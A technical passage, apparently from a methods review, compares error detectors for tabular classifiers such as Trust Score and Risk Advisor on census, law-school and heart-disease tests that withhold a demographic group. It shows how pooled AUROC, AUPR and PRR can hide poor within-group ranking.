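Few other low earners have records like C's, so the first step drops him. The nearest remaining low earner is B, and the Trust Score is 10/5 = 2, which supports the prediction. If C had stayed in, the score would have been 1/5 = 0.2.

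If we record ages in decades instead of years, the distance to A becomes 4.01 and the distance to B becomes 1. The score drops from 2 to 0.25, although the people are the same.

Standardizing the numeric columns removes the dependence on units, but the evaluator must still decide how much each column should count. If each occupation has its own yes-or-no column, two people who differ only in occupation differ in two columns, so they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. An age gap of 1.41 standard deviations, or roughly 19 years in the census table, produces the same distance. The method doesn't show whether a different occupation should matter that much. Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of representation also matters for neural networks, where an evaluator can compute distances from the raw inputs or from an internal layer.

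Columns that record group membership distort the distance scores of a group withheld from training. If women are withheld and the data has two columns for sex, a woman differs from every man in the training data in both, which adds 2 to every squared distance. Suppose her distances to the predicted class and the other class would be 1 and 2 without the sex columns, for a score of 2. With them, the distances are 1.73 and 2.45, and the score is 1.41. If the two distances were reversed, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.71. The columns push all women's scores towards 1, so in a pooled ranking their correct predictions look riskier than similar ones for men, and their errors look safer. Deleting the sex columns before computing distances avoids this.

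Trust Score also benefits from the Cleveland patients who appear again in the Statlog heart set. If a test record is a copy of a labelled record that survived the filter, its distance to its true class is 0. The score is then effectively infinite when the classifier is right, because the denominator is 0, and 0 when the classifier is wrong, because the numerator is 0. Trust Score therefore separates correct from incorrect predictions perfectly on these copies, but only because it already has their labels.

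Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about the shape of each class, a very low score implies that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier. They note that this doesn't guarantee finding errors, because the best possible classifier is often wrong too. If 55% of people with a certain record earn over $50,000, "over" is the best prediction for that record, but it is wrong for the other 45%. The theorem also assumes that the labelled and new records come from the same population, so it doesn't cover women's records scored against men's.

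In experiments on five small tables with three types of classifier, Trust Score found errors more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate, and on image data with many dimensions it was small or absent. None of these experiments withheld a group from the training data.

### Risk Advisor

Risk Advisor treats error detection as a second classification problem. After training the base classifier h, the evaluator runs it on its own training records and marks each prediction as wrong (Z = 1) or right (Z = 0). Ten more models then learn to predict Z from the record x.

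Each of the ten is a stochastic gradient-boosted tree model. Boosting builds small decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. "Stochastic" means that each tree uses only a random part of the training records. Lahoti and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose the fraction of records per tree (25%, 50% or 75%), the tree depth (three to six) and the number of trees (100 or 1,000). The ten models learn from the same data but start from different random seeds, so they differ somewhat.

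For a new record, model m gives an error probability p_m. With M = 10 models and the binary entropy H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), the method computes:

- mean error probability: p = (p_1 + … + p_M)/M
- total uncertainty: H(p)
- aleatoric uncertainty: (H(p_1) + … + H(p_M))/M
- epistemic uncertainty: H(p) minus the aleatoric uncertainty
- risk score: p + aleatoric uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty

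Lahoti and colleagues interpret p as the base classifier's model uncertainty, since a second model can learn systematic errors. They tested the three components on artificial data with two features. For logistic regression on two concentric circles, p was high where the straight boundary misclassified points. A neural network misclassified many points from a test cluster absent from the training data, with high confidence, and epistemic uncertainty was higher there, though noisy. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where two noisy crescents overlapped. These results are heat maps, so they show that each component can respond to the problem it is meant to capture, but not how reliably it does so on real tabular data.

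The epistemic part measures how much the ten models disagree about errors, not how far a record is from the training data. Suppose the base classifier is right about almost every man who works very short hours. All ten models will give an error probability near 0 in that region, and because they are trees, they will extend that estimate to records beyond it. A woman with an unusual combination of entries there would get a low p and a low epistemic uncertainty. The sex column is constant in the training data, so the models can't split on it, and being a woman does not in itself change any of the scores.

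### What the risk score formula implies

Lahoti and colleagues describe the risk score as a useful indicator of failure, not a probability or an entropy. The rest of this analysis is a deduction from their equations, not a result they report.

The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to H(p) by definition, so with the equal weights that Lahoti and colleagues used, the risk score is p + H(p). This score depends only on p, the mean error probability, and the disagreement between the ten models cancels out.

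Two records can get the same risk score even if the models in an ensemble agree on one and disagree on the other. Suppose an ensemble has two models. Both give the first record an error probability of 0.1, but for the second record one gives 0 and the other gives 0.2. The mean is 0.1 for each record, so both get a risk score of 0.57. The epistemic uncertainty is 0 for the first record and about 0.11 for the second, but the second record's aleatoric uncertainty is lower by the same amount. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that a designer who is more worried about changes in the population could give the epistemic part more weight. With a weight of 2, the second record would score 0.68 and the first would stay at 0.57.

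The score also doesn't always rise with the probability of error, p. Its slope is 1 + log₂((1 − p)/p), so the score rises until p = 2/3 and then falls.

| Mean error probability p | Entropy H(p) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.37 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A prediction that is certain to be wrong gets the same risk score as one with about a 23% chance of being wrong, and a lower score than one with a 50% chance. If no test record has a p above 2/3, the risk score and p rank the records identically, so the entropy terms don't change AUROC, AUPR or PRR. If some records are above 2/3, the formula ranks those with the highest estimated error probability lower than ranking by p would.

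How often that happens depends on the base classifier. In a two-class task, a p above one half means the opposite prediction is more likely to be right. A flexible classifier would rarely leave such a region in its training data, but a linear classifier applied to a curved pattern easily could. p is supposed to identify these systematic errors, so the formula works worst where the error model should be most useful.

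The motivation for the formula is Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. For a task with K classes, it states that

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Z | X) + P(Z = 1 | X) × log₂(K − 1)

The left side is the uncertainty about the outcome, and the right side combines the uncertainty about whether the classifier makes an error with the probability p that it does. For three classes, log₂(K − 1) is 1, so the right side has the same form as the risk score. For two classes it is 0, and the second term disappears. The census, law-school and heart-disease tasks all have two classes, so the inequality doesn't justify adding p to H(p) for them. Using H(p) alone would be worse, because it gives p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 the same score. An evaluator who wants to rank errors can use p.

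### Training errors or held-out errors

Risk Advisor learns from the errors that the base classifier makes on its own training data, and a flexible classifier may make very few. Lahoti and colleagues used forests of 1,000 trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. Each resample contains about 63% of the training records, so most of the trees were trained on any given man's actual income. If a forest is wrong about 1% of the 22,900 men in the census training set but 18% of new men, the error model has 229 errors to learn from, whereas the same number of new men would provide more than 4,000. The 229 errors may also be unrepresentative, since they include the men whose incomes were too unusual for the forest to fit even when most of its trees were trained on them.

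*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) notes that models trained on a neural network's errors may fail when the network's high training accuracy leaves few or no misclassified examples. However, in the census and law-school tests, Risk Advisor ranked the errors of random forests at least as well as those of logistic regression. The forests may have made more training errors than fully grown ones would, for example because tuning limited their depth.

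A partial remedy is to learn from a graded target. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) trains a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier predicts "over" with 70% probability and the person earns less, the target is 0.30. If the prediction is right, the target is 0.70. Correct predictions therefore also help train the network, because a narrow success has a lower target than a clear one. The longer version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports significant improvements over strong baselines in detecting errors. But the targets still come from training samples, and nearly all the targets will be close to 1 if the classifier has memorized its training data.

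Held-out errors avoid the problem. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, fit an error predictor to losses on records that the base model did not use for training, and warn that training losses would generally lead it to underestimate uncertainty. When there is no spare data, they get such losses by a method similar to cross-validation. An evaluator can adapt it to the census test as follows:

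1. Divide the 22,900 training men into five parts of 4,580.
2. Train the base classifier on four parts and record its errors on the fifth. Repeat until each part has been the fifth once.
3. Train the error model on all 22,900 records and their error marks.
4. Train the final base classifier on all the men.

The error marks come from five classifiers, each trained on 20% less data than the final one, so they probably overstate its error rate a little. This matters less for ranking than for estimating accuracy. With a random forest, the evaluator doesn't need to train the five extra classifiers and can take each man's prediction from only the trees that were not trained on his record, about 37% of them. With a tabular foundation model, the evaluator has to remove a record from the labelled input before predicting its label, because otherwise the input would contain the answer.

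Lahlou and colleagues then subtract an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because they want to know where more data would help. An evaluator looking for errors should skip this step, since a wrong prediction counts whether or not more data could have prevented it. Lahlou and colleagues also give the error predictor inputs besides x, such as an estimate of the training data's density near x and the variance of an ensemble's predictions. In their experiments, x alone was not enough for reliable estimates. But they repeatedly retrained the base model as new data arrived, which changed its errors at any given x, so this result may not hold for a classifier that stays fixed.

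Held-out errors still come from the training population. In the census test, they come from men, so they help predict errors on women only if the classifier fails on women for similar reasons. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, found some evidence that error models can help after such a shift. They trained random forests on four tables after removing most or all of a subgroup, such as 80% of the people above the median on some feature, and fitted error models to separate calibration data. The error models were poor at predicting the size of an error, explaining less than 30% of its variation. But when the missing people returned, flagging cases with a predicted error above a threshold caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually no more than a quarter of the flagged cases were false alarms, though the share reached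 40% in some tests.

Amoukou and colleagues describe removing people from the training data, but don't mention removing them from the calibration data. If the subgroup was still in the calibration set, the error model had labelled examples from that subgroup and the classifier didn't, which would make the task much easier than in the census test. They argue that when a classifier does well overall but poorly on certain subgroups, predicting its errors may be easier than predicting the outcome, because the error model only has to recognize those subgroups. This explanation fits that reading, since an error model can't learn from men's errors alone that women are such a subgroup.

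### Making the choice

The classifier's confidence is the natural starting point, because the classifier already produces it and any other detector should improve on it. An error model helps most when the base classifier is simple, such as logistic regression, because a simple classifier's errors are more likely to follow a pattern that trees can learn. For a flexible classifier, the evaluator should train the error model on held-out errors. In both cases, ranking by p is safer than ranking by the published risk score.

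Trust Score suits tables with a few, mostly numeric columns, where the distance between two people has a clear meaning. The heart-disease data is closer to this than the census table, where occupation, marital status and place in the household would dominate the distances. Trust Score is also an option when the classifier returns only a class and its training data is unavailable, because it can use any labelled sample with the same columns. An error model can use such a sample too, but it needs enough errors to learn from, and a sample of 100 patients may contain only 20 errors.

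An evaluator can also combine the detectors by adding the classifier's confidence and the Trust Score to the error model's inputs, as long as both come from classifiers and labelled records that exclude the person whose error is being predicted. A separate score, such as an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, is better for flagging people unlike those in the training data, because the results of Malinin and colleagues suggest that no single score is best at detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs.

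If no labels exist for the new population, comparing the detectors on a group withheld from training can help with the choice. For example, before using a classifier trained on men to make predictions for women, the evaluator could withhold men who have never married and compare the detectors on them. Repeating this with several groups would show whether one detector is consistently better or whether the ranking depends on which group is withheld.

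## What the sex, race and country tests found

In the census and law-school tests, withholding a group from training hardly changed how well Risk Advisor's risk score ranked errors. But the tool's epistemic uncertainty, which should be high for people unlike those in the training data, separated women from men little better than chance.

Lahoti and colleagues trained four base classifiers on each table: logistic regression, a neural network with two small hidden layers, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM). They used 70:30 splits and averaged their results over five runs. They compared each classifier's own confidence with Trust Score and with the risk score. On the census and law-school tables, they also did an ordinary run with every group in the training data.

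*Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2022) is a later, longer journal version. It lists slightly different tree depths for tuning Risk Advisor, but its AUROCs, PRRs and OOD scores are the same to two decimals, so it isn't a replication. It adds AUPR values, including those of a random score, which should equal each classifier's error rate.

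### Error AUROC with and without the withheld group

In the table below, the value before each arrow comes from the ordinary run and the value after it from the run that withheld a group from training. All values except the error rates are error AUROCs. For the forest, "own confidence" is Shaker and Hüllermeier's uncertainty measure.

| Test | Measure | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | SVM |
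|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, women withheld | Error rate | 16% → 18% | 16% → 19% | 22% → 26% | 22% → 28% |
| Census, women withheld | Own confidence | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Census, women withheld | Trust Score | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| Census, women withheld | Risk score | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
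| Law school, Black students withheld | Error rate | 19% → 21% | 15% → 17% | 28% → 31% | 31% → 34% |
| Law school, Black students withheld | Own confidence | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Law school, Black students withheld | Trust Score | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.81 → 0.82 |
| Law school, Black students withheld | Risk score | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
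| Heart disease, foreign patients withheld | Error rate | 28% | 20% | 19% | 25% |
| Heart disease, foreign patients withheld | Own confidence | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Heart disease, foreign patients withheld | Trust Score | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Heart disease, foreign patients withheld | Risk score | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On the census table, withholding women lowered the AUROC of the forest's own uncertainty the most, from 0.75 to 0.69. Trust Score's AUROC fell by 0.03 or 0.04 with every classifier, and the risk score's never changed by more than 0.01. The SVM's error rate rose from 22% to 28%, but the AUROC of its confidence also rose slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85, so the AUROC alone would not show that withholding women had done harm.

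Lahoti and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs. Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.01 for an AUROC of 0.80 measured on about 14,600 people, the size of a 30% census split. The forest's drop is much larger than that, but the changes of 0.01 could easily be noise.

On the law-school table, no AUROC moved by more than 0.01, although every classifier's error rate rose by two or three percentage points.

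The risk score beat Trust Score in all 12 combinations of table and classifier with a withheld group, and it beat the classifier's own confidence in 11. The exception was the forest on heart disease, where its own uncertainty reached 0.75 and the risk score 0.72. This difference may not mean much, because each value would have an interval of about ±0.05 even if the test contained all 687 "foreign" rows, and some of those rows are copies of Cleveland patients. The order also reverses under AUPR, where the risk score reached 0.45 and the forest's uncertainty 0.40, so the risk score probably put more errors near the top of its ranking.

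The PRR values follow the same pattern because all of them are within 0.01 of 2 × AUROC − 1. With women withheld, the risk score's PRR for the forest stayed at 0.74, while the PRR of the forest's own uncertainty fell from 0.51 in the ordinary run to 0.38. For logistic regression, the two PRRs were almost equal, at 0.57 and 0.56. In the law-school test, the risk score's PRR ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 and that of the classifiers' own confidence from 0.41 to 0.53. On heart disease, the ranges were 0.44 to 0.57 and 0.36 to 0.52.

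When women were missing from the training data, the risk score's AUPR for the forest rose from 0.61 to 0.68 because errors became more common, not because the score detected them better. Its AUROC stayed at 0.87, and the ratio of its AUPR to the error rate fell from about 2.8 to 2.6.

### Weak classifiers and easily predicted errors

The risk score may have beaten the forest's own uncertainty by a large margin partly because the forest was a poor classifier. With women withheld, the forest was wrong about 26% of people and the SVM about 28%. Predicting "under $50,000" for everyone would have been wrong for about 24%, or fewer if the test had a larger share of women than the full table. In the ordinary law-school run, the forest was wrong about 28% of students and the SVM about 31%. Always predicting "pass" would have been wrong for about 20% at most, whichever version of the label Lahoti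 and colleagues used.

They don't comment on these error rates. One possible explanation is that they gave the rarer outcome extra weight in training, which makes a classifier find more of the rare cases but make more errors overall, though they don't mention doing so.

A weak classifier makes errors that are easier to predict. In the extreme case, a classifier always predicts "under $50,000" and its errors are exactly the high earners, so predicting its errors means predicting income. Boosted trees that predict income well will get a high error AUROC on this classifier, but the evaluator would do better to use them as the base classifier.

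The formula of Traub and colleagues takes both accuracy and AUROC into account. Applied to the census test with women withheld, it gives these average rates of undetected errors:

| Base classifier | Error rate | Undetected errors, own confidence | Undetected errors, risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Neural network | 19% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Random forest | 26% | 9.3% | 5.9% |
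| SVM | 28% | 6.9% | 6.5% |

Logistic regression using its own confidence alone leaves fewer undetected errors than the forest with Risk Advisor, even though its AUROC is lower (0.78 against 0.87). The law-school test gives a similar result: the neural network using its own confidence leaves 4.8%, and the forest using the risk score leaves 7.8%. An evaluator who can replace the classifier should therefore try replacing it before adding a detector. If the classifier is fixed, for example because a hospital bought it, the reduction from 9.3% to 5.9% is still valuable.

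### What the pooled results leave out

Lahoti and colleagues calculated every AUROC in these experiments on the withheld and familiar groups together, and they did not tabulate error rates for each group. The only information about errors in a single group comes from charts of a later experiment, in which they retrained the logistic regression on extra labelled cases. In the version of these charts in Lahoti (2021), *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning*, the accuracy scale starts at about 86% for women, 74% for Black students and 60% for Swiss patients, so before retraining the classifier was wrong about roughly 14% of women, 26% of Black students and 40% of Swiss patients.

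These rough figures suggest that the classifier was wrong less often about women than about men. If a third of the people in the census test were women, a pooled error rate of 18% implies that it was wrong about 20% of the men. But it still did worse on women than a rule that predicts an income under $50,000 for every woman, which is wrong for only 11% of them.

With these error rates, women make up both members of only about 9% of the pairs that contain one wrong and one right prediction. If the AUROC of logistic regression's confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.50 among women and all other pairs were ranked as before, the pooled AUROC would fall by only 0.03, to 0.77. The observed value is 0.78. So the small drop in the table could mean that confidence became slightly worse at ranking errors for everyone, or that it became nearly useless for ranking them among women.

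The problem is more severe for the law-school test. If the test contained 30% of each group, about 410 of its 6,200 students were Black, and only about one pair in 200 consisted of two Black students. A risk score no better than chance among Black students would lower the pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. The stable law-school results are therefore almost no evidence that the detectors work for Black students.

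Separate AUROCs for each group would help, but they wouldn't determine which detector is better overall. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) gives an example in which one score has a higher AUROC than another within every group and on every mixture of two groups, but a lower AUROC on some mixtures of three or more groups.

The results joined by each arrow in the table also come from different classifiers, and in the census test the one trained only on men had a third less data. The two classifiers make different errors, so a change in AUROC may come from the smaller training set or from the different errors the detector has to find, rather than from how it responds to women. In the law-school test, the people tested may also differ, because the ordinary run includes students who are neither White nor Black.

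A cleaner comparison would keep the classifier trained on men, along with its detector, and compute the error AUROC separately for the test men, the test women and everyone together. This would take little computing. Lahoti and colleagues have published their code, and they report that the base classifiers trained in minutes on the census table and Risk Advisor in seconds.

For heart disease there is no ordinary run for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the risk score's 0.72 to 0.79 is a decline. A test on Cleveland patients alone would not have settled this. A 30% split has about 91 patients, and with 17 errors among them, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.89. Cross-validation over all 303 patients would narrow the interval to roughly 0.67 to 0.83, but a substantial drop could still go undetected.

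### Telling new people from familiar ones

Lahoti and colleagues also tested how well the scores identified people from the withheld group, using equal numbers of familiar and new people. The values below are OOD AUROCs. The "own score" is the classifier's confidence, except for the forest, where it is epistemic uncertainty.

| Test | Score | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | SVM |
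|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Own score | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Women | Trust Score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Women | Risk Advisor's epistemic uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Black students | Own score | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Black students | Trust Score | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Black students | Risk Advisor's epistemic uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
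| Foreign heart patients | Own score | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Foreign heart patients | Trust Score | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Foreign heart patients | Risk Advisor's epistemic uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Risk Advisor's epistemic uncertainty did best on Black students, where it beat the other scores with all four classifiers. On the heart patients, its result ranged from 0.54 with the neural network to 0.74 with the forest. The duplicated Statlog patients limit how high any of the scores could go in that test. For women, Risk Advisor's result ranged from 0.48 to 0.57.

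In 2021, Lahoti and colleagues wrote that epistemic uncertainty always scored above 0.5 and that it beat confidence and Trust Score on every dataset with every classifier. Their table contradicts both claims. Epistemic uncertainty scored 0.48 for the SVM on the census data, and for the neural network on heart disease it scored 0.54, below both confidence (0.63) and Trust Score (0.65). Lahoti's thesis repeats the first claim.

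In the journal version, Lahoti and colleagues wrote instead that epistemic uncertainty was well above 0.5 in most cases. For the census data, they described it as only slightly above 0.5 but still much better than all the baselines. "Slightly above 0.5" fits the average of the four census values, 0.53, but not the SVM's value, which was still 0.48. They also overlooked the forest's own epistemic uncertainty, which had the best score for identifying women, 0.64.

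The Risk Advisor paper attributes the weak census result to the table's "sophisticated feature distribution", which it says makes women harder to identify as a new group. But a linear model can infer most people's sex from the other columns and the outcome, so the table does contain the information. Risk Advisor's epistemic uncertainty doesn't use this information directly, because it measures disagreement about the classifier's errors.

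For three of the four classifiers, confidence had an OOD AUROC below 0.5 on the census data, which means that the classifiers were usually more confident about women than about men. That is a failure at OOD detection, but not necessarily at error detection. Consider a perfect error detector, which gives every wrong prediction a score of 1 and every right one a score of 0. Counting ties as half, its OOD AUROC is

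0.5 + (error rate in the new group − error rate in the familiar group)/2

The formula gives 0.47 for women, whose error rate is 14%, compared with 20% for men. A detector that found every error with no false alarms would therefore rank women as slightly less risky than men. For Black students, the error rate is about 26%, compared with 21% for the comparison group, and the formula gives about 0.53. Even perfect error detection would barely help identify either group.

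New data can also be easy to identify when errors are hard to predict. Lahoti and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the quality of white wines and tested them on white and red wines together. Epistemic uncertainty identified the red wines well, with OOD AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91, but the risk score's error AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.75. On the census data, the risk score's error AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87, while epistemic uncertainty had an OOD AUROC of 0.48 to 0.57 for identifying women. A detector can therefore keep its error AUROC on a new population without detecting that part of the population is new.

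Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that image classifiers have the same problem. Confidence scores measure uncertainty about which label is right, not about whether an input comes from the training population. They think ensembles and other ways of modelling epistemic uncertainty don't remove this mismatch, because a model trained only to separate the training classes need not learn what distinguishes other inputs.

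Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a standard distance score had an OOD AUROC of only 0.537. As a best case, they also trained a linear classifier on larger networks' features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder sets, because the networks had not learned the features that would distinguish them.

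The census case is easier in this respect because an evaluator can still use the original columns instead of relying on what a classifier learned from them. If the table has a sex column, a simple check for values absent from the training data would flag every woman.

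## Scoring the detector group by group

A detector that flags every woman can get a good error AUROC if the classifier makes more errors on women than on men, even though it doesn't separate wrong predictions about women from correct ones. An evaluator has to split the pooled AUROC into within-group and between-group parts to see whether a detector ranks errors inside each group or only separates the groups.

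### A score that only identifies the group

Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on the 1,000 people in group A and 300 errors on the 1,000 people in group B. A detector gives everyone in B the same high risk score and everyone in A the same low one. All scores within a group are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 in each group, but it is about 0.72 when the groups are pooled.

The 350 wrong and 1,650 right predictions form 577,500 pairs, which are of four kinds:

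| Wrong prediction from | Right prediction from | Pairs | Share of all pairs | AUROC for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 47,500 | 8.2% | 0.5 |
| B | B | 210,000 | 36.4% | 0.5 |
| B | A | 285,000 | 49.4% | 1 |
| A | B | 35,000 | 6.1% | 0 |

Almost half of the pairs compare an error in B with a correct prediction in A. The detector orders all of these pairs correctly just by ranking B above A. The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, is 0.72.

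The same split works for any score. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved it for scores that predict an outcome. With errors as the positive class, it becomes:

pooled AUROC = sum over all g and h of (share of errors in g) × (share of right predictions in h) × AUROC(g, h)

Here g and h run over the groups, and AUROC(g, h) is the AUROC computed on wrong predictions from g and right predictions from h. When g and h are the same group, this is the within-group AUROC. The other terms are cross-group AUROCs, which Kallus and Zhou call xAUC.

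In *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, Sudjianto and Liu (2025) present the same split as the first of its kind, although Kallus and Zhou had published it six years earlier. Their smallest example has six people in two groups, with a pooled AUROC of 0.89 but a within-group AUROC of 0.5 in one group. That 0.5 comes from only two pairs, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is too small to show that the method finds weak groups reliably.

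*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut for a score that depends only on which of two groups a person is in. The pooled AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between one group's share of the errors and its share of the right predictions. In the example, B has 85.7% of the errors and 42.4% of the right predictions, which gives 0.5 + 0.433/2, or 0.72 again. If the classifier got worse and made 600 errors on B, the same useless detector would have a pooled AUROC of 0.81.

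The same fault appears in work on language models. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found that a probe of a model's internal state early in a maths solution predicted success with an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

### Good ranking that the pooled value misses

The opposite can also happen. Keep the same two groups, but suppose the detector has a within-group AUROC of 0.85 in each. Suppose also that the classifier is overconfident about B, so that everyone in B gets a lower risk score than anyone in A. Every error in B then ranks below every right prediction in A, and the pooled AUROC is

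(0.082 + 0.364) × 0.85 + 0.494 × 0 + 0.061 × 1 ≈ 0.44

The pooled AUROC of 0.44 is worse than guessing. Even with perfect ranking inside both groups, it would be only 0.51. Adding a constant to B's scores to put everyone in B above everyone in A would raise the pooled AUROC to 0.87 without changing the order inside either group.

The pooled AUROC can be lower than the AUROC inside each group even when the groups have the same error rate. If A and B had the same size and error rate, and all of B's scores were below all of A's, the two cross-group terms would be 0 and 1 with equal weight. The pooled AUROC would then be 0.675, against 0.85 inside each group. He and colleagues show that the gap between the pooled AUROC and the average within-group AUROC equals the share of cross-group pairs times the gap between the average cross-group and within-group values, where each average is weighted by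 number of pairs.

That weighting can hide a failure in one group. In the example, 82% of the within-group pairs are in B, because B has more errors, so a failure in A would barely change the pair-weighted average. He and colleagues therefore recommend looking at each group's value as well as the average.

### Reading the cross-group terms

Within-group AUROCs can be similar even when the cross-group terms differ widely. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A higher score meant a lower predicted risk of reoffending. The AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among White defendants, so the model seemed to work slightly better for Black defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored White defendants who reoffended in only 60% of pairs, while White defendants who did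 not reoffend outscored Black defendants who reoffended in 81% of pairs.

On the census table, the within-group AUROCs for predicting income were 0.92 for Black people and 0.90 for White people. The model scored high-earning Black people above low-earning White people 87% of the time, and high-earning White people above low-earning Black people 94% of the time. A second method, which trained the model to rank well overall, had about the same gaps on both tables. These scores predict outcomes, not errors, but the AUROCs for an error detector are calculated the same way.

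For error detection, a gap between the two cross-group terms isn't necessarily a fault. A detector that gives everyone in A a risk of 5% and everyone in B a risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated within each group if those are the groups' actual error rates, yet its cross-group terms are as far apart as possible, at 0 and 1. Kallus and Zhou caution that when groups have different outcome rates, treating such a gap as unfair assumes that people from each group should face similar risks of being misranked regardless of those rates. NeurIPS (2019), which accepted their paper, described this in its summary of the reviews as a potential weakness of the measure, though not a fatal one.

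The direction of the gap is more informative. If B has the higher error rate, errors in B should normally outrank correct predictions in A more often than errors in A outrank correct predictions in B. If the reverse is true, the scores probably understate the risk in B.

The gap between the two cross-group terms should be reported with the terms themselves. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2020) shows two ways to rank nine people from two groups. The order within each group is the same in both rankings, and in each ranking the two cross-group terms equal each other, so the gap is zero. But the pooled AUROC is 0.56 in one ranking and 0.83 in the other.

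An evaluator can close a gap between the cross-group terms by rescaling one group's scores. On the COMPAS data, Kallus and Zhou applied an increasing function to one group's scores, which brought both terms to about 0.72 and lowered the pooled AUROC only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.730. But choosing such a function requires outcomes from both groups, so an evaluator can't do this for a withheld group until its outcomes are known.

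### How error rates change AUPR and PRR

AUPR's dependence on the error rate also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose a detector gives a high risk score to 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct predictions in each of two groups, and a low score to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.80 in both groups, whatever their error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Errors with a high score | 40 | 240 |
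| Right predictions with a high score | 190 | 140 |
| Precision among high scores | 17% | 63% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPR | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| AUPR divided by the error rate | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The detector separates errors from correct predictions equally well in groups A and B. Yet its AUPR is almost four times as high in B, and dividing AUPR by the error rate makes the detector look better in A.

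Using pooled AUPR to choose between detectors can also favour one group. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that swapping two neighbouring items ranked in the wrong order always raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPR more when the items are near the top of the ranking. Since the group with more positives tends to fill the top, improvements in that group tend to raise AUPR more.

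They simulated this with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of people were positive. At each step, they tried 15 random rearrangements of the scores and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by AUPR made it worse in the group with fewer positives. They also trained many boosted-tree models on four real datasets, including the census and law-school ones, and compared groups by sex and race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, but AUPR favoured the group with more positives where the rates differed more.

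With errors as positives, AUPR therefore favours detectors that work well in the group where the classifier makes the most errors. That may be acceptable if reviewers can open only the few riskiest files and don't mind which group they come from, but AUPR is a poor way to choose a detector that should work for every group.

The oracle version of PRR is 0.60 in both groups, but Traub and colleagues' formula gives an average rate of undetected errors of 1.1% in group A and 8.7% in group B.

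Versions of PRR that average the accuracy of the remaining cases change with the error rate, though not by much in this example. Averaged over every possible share of rejected cases, the PRR is 0.66 in A and 0.63 in B. Pooling the groups causes a bigger distortion. The score that only identifies the group has an oracle PRR of 0 within each group but 0.43 when the groups are pooled.

Sudjianto and Liu suggest reporting the Brier score alongside AUROC, because it is an average over people and so has no cross-group pairs. It can be used when the detector's scores are probabilities of error, and lower is better. However, it also depends on the error rate. A detector that gives everyone their group's error rate can't rank errors within either group, but its Brier score is about 0.05 in A and 0.21 in B.

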